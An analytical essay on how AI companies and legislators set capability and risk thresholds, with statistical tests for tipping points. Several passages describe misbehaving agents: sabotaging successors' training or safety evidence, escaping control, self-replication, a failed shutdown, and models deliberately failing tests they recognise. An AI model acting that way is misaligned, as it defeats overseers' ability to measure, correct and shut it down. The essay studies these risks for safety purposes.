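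The argument for tripwires is mainly about timing. Strict safeguards are expensive, and a company that adopted all of them years early would fall behind its competitors for little benefit, while one that waited for proof of danger might not have time to build them. People who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does, and engineers can start work on the safeguards and the tests in the meantime. The tripwire has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready before the danger is serious, but risk doesn't have to jump at that point.

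A tripwire also works only if models do not leap over it between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, addressed this with a margin. The company meant to design its tests so that a model would set them off well before it became dangerous, with room for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish this margin. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, and added that it might need numerical predictions in future. Whether the margin was safe therefore depended on the continuity view being right about ability, whatever the shape of the risk curve.

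### What the companies watch for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from treating self-replication as a separate threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included one for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company dropped it in February 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed ARA as a subject of study but set no threshold for it. These changes fit the view that the ability to replicate is more useful as a sign of other abilities than as the point where catastrophe becomes likely.

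The companies now pay more attention to AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. It treats the research threshold as met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress, which has three conditions:

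- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

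Doubling the overall rate of progress can require tripling the rate of software progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling that rate means fitting two normal years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, software has to improve 27-fold in that year, which normally takes three years.

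The other two companies set their thresholds at different points on the same scale. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a "High" level, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and a "Critical" level. A model could reach the Critical level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, with no number specified, and another for a model that can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost.

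| Concern | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | No separate threshold | Under study | No separate threshold |
| Speeding up AI research | Twice the earlier pace | A new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | "Substantially" faster than in the past |
| Replacing researchers | All research scientists and engineers | A superhuman research scientist | Any team that works on improving AI |
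| Sabotage or escape from control | Could irreversibly raise the odds of catastrophe | Under study | Could get round basic oversight |

None of these speeds is a runaway point. By the earlier formula, a self-improvement loop needs a strength of only 0.8 to produce a steady fivefold speed-up in software progress and 0.67 to produce the threefold speed-up in Anthropic's example, both below the runaway point of one. Anthropic tries to exclude such cases with its condition about further acceleration, but applying that condition requires forecasting whether the loop will strengthen.

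That condition can also exclude cases that deserve concern. In July, Anthropic revised the definition to clarify that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend will probably stay steady. But as an earlier example showed, research can slow from the moment AI takes it over and still make software sixteen times as efficient within a year. Safety work might fall behind just as badly in that case.

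Companies differ on how danger changes at their thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its levels as those at which models may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without extra precautions, which is compatible with danger rising smoothly as ability grows. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI came closest to claiming that the danger changes in kind. A model at the High level would make existing dangers significantly worse, while one at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI offered no evidence that a particular level of ability separated the two kinds of danger. It has since put more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

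In Anthropic's text about research, danger arrives sooner because faster progress brings on the other threats in its policy "very quickly". Its threshold for sabotage is closer to a point of no return, because it covers AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly make a later worldwide catastrophe much more likely, in a way that nobody could undo. For example, an agent inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

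This sabotage threshold depends only partly on ability. To meet it, systems must have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing, and people must rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore reach the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a better one. Anthropic also expects the required precautions to increase gradually. While the risk is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument that the systems lack the ability may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company would add monitoring, restrictions on what agents can access, and evidence that the agents are not inclined to deceive. This is a sensible response to a gradually rising risk, although it leaves outsiders with no single test result to check.

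### How Anthropic gave up its fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was much more rigid. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. A model that reached the ARA threshold would need the third level's safeguards. It would reach that threshold if it could do half of a set of test tasks at least one time in ten.

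In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not by itself trigger the stricter safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the old threshold justified the third level's safeguards. One critic pointed out that Anthropic had already been treating the old threshold only as a warning while the policy still made it binding, though no model had crossed it.

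The same revision added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split that threshold into two, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be excellent at programming and poor at biology, so a single overall level would not describe it accurately.

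The threshold for junior research work then became harder to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report anyway, so that its safety case would not depend on that judgement.

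Later that month, version 3.0 extended this approach to the whole policy. Anthropic kept capability thresholds but stopped attaching a fixed list of future safeguards to each one, which it had found "overly rigid". For each threshold, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, such as that its AI systems will not carry out irreversible sabotage. Anthropic said it left the details open because AI changes too fast for anyone to specify the right tests in advance and because nobody yet knows which safeguards will be enough.

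The rewrite also weakened what Anthropic promises to do alone. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it can't yet argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model past the research threshold, though a company is rarely sure how far ahead it is.

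Moving from fixed lists to arguments also makes safety depend on the quality of the arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because later tests and experience showed that the model could not automate research in key fields. A fixed test would have been cruder but would have left less room for such mistakes.

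### The threshold at two

The doubling rule was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration suggested by leading indicators, signs that appear before new models' test scores, at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than its own models had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued. It concluded, with less confidence than before, that the threshold had not been met, as SiliconANGLE reported.

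The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR reviewed the report and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

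Two years of progress take twelve months at twice the normal pace, and five or six days longer at 1.97 times. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If the estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's later figure for October, for which values near 1.3 and 3 would both have been unsurprising, the true acceleration had about a 48 per cent chance of being above two. An estimate of 2.03 would have raised that chance only to about 52 per cent, but a yes-or-no rule would have given the opposite answer.

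METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If risk jumped when the pace doubled, METR could hardly have been so much more confident about the risk than about whether the models had crossed the threshold. METR treated the threshold as an early warning, which is appropriate for a threshold set well before serious danger.

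The date of the crossing also depends on the measure used. By one leading indicator, Anthropic's acceleration had almost reached a factor of two in July. Estimates from its version of the Epoch index, which scores finished models, were lower and came later. Mowshowitz recounts that they rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7, and then to about 1.9 once analysts included newer internal models. When METR concluded in November that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled, Cotra read the policy and judged that the company had already crossed its threshold.

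Anthropic's position changed over a series of filings for its planned stock-market listing, whose wording Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

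In its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold and judged it not close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are consistent, because the documentation concerns a single model and the later declaration concerns where the company's research is heading. But the consequences are unclear, because the policy requires an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports once they cover a model that crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming such a model. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

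Allowing a company to act on expectations makes sense when progress is fast. If it takes six months of test scores to establish that the pace has doubled, the company has already made a normal year's progress by the time it is sure, and its decision may come too late to be useful. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

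The trial partly supports Karnofsky's case. The threshold led Anthropic to estimate its acceleration and explain its reasoning, gave METR a specific claim to dispute, and led to a disclosure to investors, whom a company can't lightly mislead. It worked less well as a trigger, because Anthropic defined the threshold, held most of the evidence, decided whether it had crossed, and would largely decide what to do next. On a smooth scale, people can always argue about a result near the line, and Anthropic had the most to lose from a strict reading.

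One remedy would be to add precautions in steps as the estimate rises. A company might have to give outsiders more access at 1.5 times the normal pace, strengthen security at 1.75 and pause for review at 2.5, with the burden of proof on the company throughout. An error of 0.03 would then matter less, because no single threshold would trigger all the precautions. Anthropic hints at something similar in its policy, writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible. Such a scheme would be harder to explain to the public and would still require someone trustworthy to make the estimate.

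### Lines in law

Legislators need thresholds that courts can apply, so they often use quantities that are easy to count. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

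These numbers determine which developers the law covers, but they are poor guides to planning ability and become poorer as software improves. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a model that needed 10^26 operations with about 10^25 two years later, well below California's threshold. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A huge model with no access to tools may also do little harm, even if it exceeds the threshold.

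SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of the developer or user. The definition is only part of a risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no maximum probability. It also covers events far smaller than a worldwide catastrophe. In its policy, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

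Companies still largely choose their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. Such rules make it easier for outsiders to see a company's thresholds and object when it changes them, but they don't ensure that the thresholds are well chosen. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

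The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Banning precursors is a reasonable response to the fear of a point of no return, because it lets regulators intervene while people can still switch the system off. A ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed might be impossible to enforce.

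It is hard to choose traits specific enough to single out dangerous systems. Like Carlsmith's necessary conditions, a precursor is present in dangerous systems but may also be present in many harmless ones. Goal-directed planning, for instance, is probably necessary for an AI system to seize power on its own, but ordinary coding agents also plan. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November 2026, makes this complaint about the bill. Supporters could reply that a ban should cover some harmless systems if the alternative is to miss a dangerous one. That reply is strongest if danger rises steeply just beyond the precursors. It is weaker if danger rises gradually, because regulators could then tighten the rules in stages as evidence came in.

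In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban has a clearer connection to a possible runaway point, but AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, so legislators would have to specify how much help is too much. Anthropic revised its own definition twice in the five months after February 2026 and still conceded that the onset of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can revise its definition when a hard case comes up, but a law with penalties has to give developers fair warning of what it forbids.

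## What would show that a threshold is real

Companies and legislators can put a decision line wherever they like, but the claim that danger itself changes at some level of planning ability is a factual one that evidence could refute. Such a claim should pass four tests. Whoever makes it should name the variable and the critical level in advance, a mechanism should explain the change, the change should appear on more than one measure, and a break should fit the data better than a smooth curve does. If the threshold is claimed to be a point of no return, reversing the cause should also fail to reverse the effect.

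### Naming the level in advance

People who search enough data for a sudden change will find one. If analysts look for a break in 20 unrelated measures of AI ability, using a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Searching a single measure at many dates causes the same problem. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tested 432 overlapping stretches of the temperature record for signs that global warming had sped up, and required stronger evidence from each one to compensate.

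Fixing the criterion in advance also prevents analysts from adjusting the claim to fit the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, and reported that this fell just short of a doubling. An analyst who chose the criterion afterwards could have set it at 1.9 and reported an acceleration.

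Some claims about AI are specific enough to test. In the simple model of self-funding agents, for example, the runaway point is earnings of $1,080 a month per copy when people shut down 4 per cent of copies a month. If large populations earning $1,200 a month per copy kept dying out under the same conditions, the model would be wrong. A claim about "fully autonomous" agents is much harder to test while people disagree about which agents qualify.

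### A mechanism that predicts something else

*Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) reserves "tipping point" for abrupt shifts caused by positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. If the Amazon loses trees, for example, less water evaporates from the forest, so less rain falls and more trees die. Runaway copying and self-improvement would work in a similar way. A claim that danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours is unsupported without a similar explanation of what happens at 100 hours.

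Knowing the mechanism behind a threshold is useful because it lets testers predict more than the change itself. Systems near a tipping point recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Populations of AI agents should show a similar slowdown near a runaway point. Suppose testers release 1,000 copies of an agent into a sealed network while defenders try to remove them. If each copy leads on average to 0.5 new copies per round, the expected population falls below one after 10 rounds. At 0.9 this takes 66 rounds, and at 0.99 almost 700. Testers could therefore detect that the runaway point was near before any population grew. Likewise, as a self-improvement loop nears its own runaway point, a one-off boost to research should produce a longer series of further gains.

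A real feedback loop may not produce a tipping point, because other processes can counteract it. Rietkerk and colleagues note that simple models of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation often collapse abruptly, while the most detailed climate models rarely do. The detailed models may include stabilising processes that the simple ones leave out, although they may also be too stable. Most models of runaway AI are simple and isolate one feedback loop, so they may show sharper thresholds than would occur in reality.

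### More than one measure

Whether progress appears to cross a threshold can depend on how it is measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments, giving each human or AI researcher 40 hours of processor time per problem. The leading models' efficiency, measured by how much processor time they needed to match an expert's result, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final results from the same runs doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

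One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly towards the end of a long run. A slightly better model can reach the expert's score many hours sooner, so a small gain in quality looks like a large gain in speed. Both measures are legitimate, and a company short of chips would care a great deal about speed, but the break is poor evidence that research skill jumped in every respect. The dispute over emergent abilities was also partly about the choice of score.

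A runaway point, where a population of agents goes from shrinking to growing, is less dependent on the choice of scale than a steep rise is, because changing the scale can't change whether the population is growing or shrinking.

### A break or a bend

Statistical tests for a break often compare the fit of one straight line with the fit of two, so they can find a break in a smooth curve. For example, the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 rise smoothly from 0 to 100. Replacing the best single line with two lines that meet at 5 cuts the squared error by more than 90 per cent, even though the curve has no break there.

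Vera-Valdés proves a general version of this result. Given enough data, a break test will come out positive for any trend that steadily accelerates, so a positive result shows only that the pace has changed. Jaffe and Sherburn's test has this limitation. On a logarithmic scale, two lines fit their efficiency measure much better than one, but a smoothly accelerating curve might fit just as well.

The date of a reported break can mislead too. Vera-Valdés tested five temperature records directly for gradual acceleration. The acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one record and mid-2024 in another, and it was still undetectable in two at the end of 2025, although all five records cover the same planet. These dates show when the evidence became strong enough, which may be long after the warming began to speed up.

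When curve-fitting alone cannot settle whether a trend will level off, more data can. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted AI progress with curves that level off and predicted a near-term plateau, whereas METR's exponential trend implied ever faster growth. The paper appeared in February, and in November time horizons were still growing exponentially.

### Reversing the cause

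In a system with a tipping point, collapse and recovery happen at different levels of pressure. A forest that collapses when rainfall drops below some level may need much more rain to grow back. Scientists call this hysteresis. Arctic summer sea ice seems to lack it, since the ice shrinks roughly in proportion to warming and could return if the planet cooled.

Groups of AI agents could behave similarly. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, growth sustains itself above about 463 agents. If a company deployed 1,000 and then stopped, the population would keep growing even though the original cause was gone. This would not yet be a point of no return, because staff might still be able to delete most of the agents.

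For a true point of no return, the means of reversal must also fail. Yudkowsky gives an example from spaceflight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA had designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates so that engineers could fix mistakes. In 1982, NASA sent an update to protect the lander's battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

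A company can rehearse shutting down its agents, and the failure of an automatic shutdown at OpenAI in September shows why it should. But a successful drill only shows that the shutdown works on the agents in the drill. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would let an agent try to make its own removal impossible.

### False alarms and missed transitions

Ecologists have tried for years to detect approaching collapses from signs such as slower recovery and larger fluctuations. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured how reliable these signs are. For each of three data sets, the study simulated 500 histories of a system approaching collapse and 500 of a stable one. It then counted how many collapses each method detected when set to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

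| Data set | Observations | Caught by rising variability | Caught by fitting models of both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice cores | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that raises the alarm for 5 per cent of stable systems and 5 per cent of collapsing ones is useless. Even with the better method, most alarms would be false if collapses were rare. If 10 of 100 systems like the water fleas were approaching collapse, it would detect three or four of them and raise four or five false alarms among the other 90. Trends in AI often rest on equally little data. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, for instance, appears in results from 13 models.

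These were also favourable conditions, because every simulated collapse was of the kind the methods are designed to detect. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs without ever collapsing. Better data collection can also produce a false sign. Rietkerk and colleagues show that variability can appear to grow only because a record contains more observations in later years. Reports of misbehaving AI agents could likewise multiply because companies improve their monitoring.

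Selective records add to the problem. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* warns that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will tend to find warning signs, since large fluctuations may have helped cause the collapse. They also need to follow systems that did not collapse. AI researchers would therefore need to study capable agents that ran for months without incident as carefully as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

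Some transitions give no warning. A sudden shock or a run of bad luck can push a system into a new state while it still looks stable, and a fast enough change leaves no time for warning signs to appear. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency markets, adds that infrequent data can hide a short warning period. If an AI company ran a full set of tests every three months, it could easily miss a change that took three weeks.

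### Why nobody can measure the risk curve directly

To measure how the risk of catastrophe changes with agents' ability, researchers would have to release agents of each ability level many times under the same conditions and count the catastrophes. But they have only one world in which to do this, and its defences change along with the agents. Catastrophes are also rare, and the first one could prevent further trials.

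Carlsmith examines this last problem in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). At some point, AI agents may be able to take over the world if they try. From then on, people's safety depends on what the agents choose to do, and no longer on limits to what they can do. The "first critical try" is the first time this is true, and people won't necessarily know when it happens. Carlsmith distinguishes versions in which one agent could take over alone, several could do so by coordinating, or many could disempower humanity without coordinating if enough of them sought power within the same few weeks or years. Each version has its own critical point, which depends on how strong the rest of the world is.

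Carlsmith points out that people can still learn from smaller failures. The first moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough in less dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky's counterexample is Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there. Both writers accept that earlier tests teach something, but neither example can settle whether they would teach enough in the case of AI.

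Rare events make direct measurement impractical even without this problem. Suppose each deployment of a model below some threshold has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each one above it has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If developers made 1,000 deployments a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would go from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. The number of deployments *n* that gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe above the threshold satisfies

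1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n* = 0.95,

so *n* is about 3,000. It would take three years to have a good chance of confirming the threshold this way, and the confirmation would be a catastrophe.

A record without catastrophes is some evidence that the risk has not jumped. The chance of 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe is 97 per cent if the risk per deployment stayed at 1 in 100,000, and 5 per cent if it rose to 1 in 1,000. Someone who initially thought these two equally likely should, after seeing that record, put the chance of the higher risk at about 5 per cent. But if the risk had risen to 1 in 10,000, the chance of the same record would be 74 per cent, so the record could hardly rule out a tenfold jump. For extinction, such a record is arguably even weaker evidence, because nobody would survive to observe a record that included one.

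### What can stand in for catastrophes

One substitute is to test each part of a possible disaster separately. Suppose an agent can cause a catastrophe only by getting past a company's access controls, monitoring and emergency shutdown, and each fails one time in ten. Testers could estimate each failure rate fairly well from a few hundred trials. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If a single stolen password defeats all three, the rate could be as high as one in ten. Testers therefore have to look for shared weaknesses as well as individual ones.

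Near misses provide evidence much faster than catastrophes. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, crossing the threshold in the earlier example would raise the near-miss rate from 1 in 1,000 deployments to 1 in 10. Above the threshold, 29 deployments would then give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But the ratio may not stay constant. Near misses could become rarer as the danger grew, because clumsy agents fail in ways people notice, while an agent like Bensinger's patient general would wait until it expected to win.

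Simulations allow thousands of attempts without real victims, so they are the only practical way to test a complete attack repeatedly. But like NASA's vacuum chamber, they reproduce only the conditions their designers thought to include.

Developers can also track ability on a continuous scale instead of waiting for one alarming result. METR's 2024 protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities recommends a measure with roughly even steps rather than a single indicator. This lets people forecast the next model's score, state a safety margin in meaningful units and see how soon a company will need stronger precautions. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level four times as long as those at the level below, and combines the success rates into a time horizon in hours.

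Two hypothetical agents in the protocol show the advantage. One has a horizon of 1.7 hours and the other 8.2, but both fail every task that would take a person more than 16 hours. If testers used only a month-long task, such as writing a worm that takes over a network, both agents would score zero, and a later agent's success would seem sudden. METR acknowledged that the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI or its danger, and that nobody had verified that the scale was smooth.

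Pretraining loss is another candidate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI companies use it as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. Loss changes by small amounts and is hard to score generously, but no one has shown how a given loss translates into a chance of catastrophe.

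### Tests that hide a threshold or invent one

Most of these substitutes assume that agents do their best and behave normally during tests, but an agent that recognises a test may do neither. Suppose three successive models can succeed at a dangerous task 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time, and recognise the test 0, 50 and 90 per cent of the time. If they fail on purpose whenever they recognise it, they score 30, 25 and 7 per cent, and the danger seems to be falling. If testers then build a more realistic version that the third model never recognises, its score rises from 7 to 70 per cent. This jump would look like a threshold, although the underlying ability rose evenly.

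An agent's ability to recognise tests can also cause false alarms. An agent that believes a computer network is a training exercise may attack it freely, yet leave a real hospital's network alone. Testers would then overestimate its willingness to do harm. A successor that was worse at telling exercises from reality could mistake a real network for an exercise and attack it.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Under METR's protocol, the effort is sufficient when another team could not quickly and predictably get better results. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep thinking while it waited for results. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 per cent, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the recent pace, though the uncertainty range included no gain. A larger improvement in testing method could make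 every new model seem to improve suddenly when testers adopted it.

Retesting older models with the new method would expose this error, because their scores would rise too. Deliberate failure is harder to catch. Under METR's protocol, testers should read failed runs and check that agents do better on easier tasks than on harder ones. An agent that fails a simple hacking task but passes several difficult ones may be failing on purpose, though a clever enough agent could make its failures look more natural.

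### Evidence that should change minds

Both views are compatible with fast progress, serious danger and self-reinforcing processes, so evidence for any of these favours neither view. But they lead to different predictions about what people will see as agents improve.

| Evidence | If risk rises smoothly | If risk changes at a critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | Their number and severity rise step by step | They give little indication of what happens past the point |
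| Safeguards that worked on the last model | They work slightly less well on the next one | They fail badly once agents pass the point |
| Risk estimates from weaker models | They stay roughly accurate for stronger ones | They are accurate up to the point and far too low beyond it |

People who expect a smooth rise should change their minds if someone predicts a change at a specific critical level and it appears there, in several companies' models and on more than one measure. For example, a group might predict that agents able to earn twice their running costs will spread through a realistic sealed network despite active defenders, while slightly weaker ones will die out. If the prediction held, it would establish a runaway point. To show that the risk of catastrophe rises steeply there, the group would also need evidence that defences outside the laboratory would fail over the same narrow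 range. People who expect a smooth rise should be even more worried if agents that had never made a clumsy attempt to escape control suddenly made a competent one, because their case for learning from small failures depends on clumsy attempts coming first.

People who expect a critical point should change their minds if agents pass the level they named and little else changes. Suppose agents with public weights could support themselves, many people released them, and the populations repeatedly died out or remained a nuisance at about the rate earlier tests had predicted. That would be strong evidence against the claim that danger begins when agents can sustain themselves. Anyone who then moves the critical point to a higher level should say in advance what would count against the new one. A long series of failed takeover attempts, each slightly more capable than the last, would also support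 the view that danger rises smoothly.

A few years without any takeover attempts should not change either side's view much, because agents with no wish to take over and agents waiting for better odds would both make no attempts.
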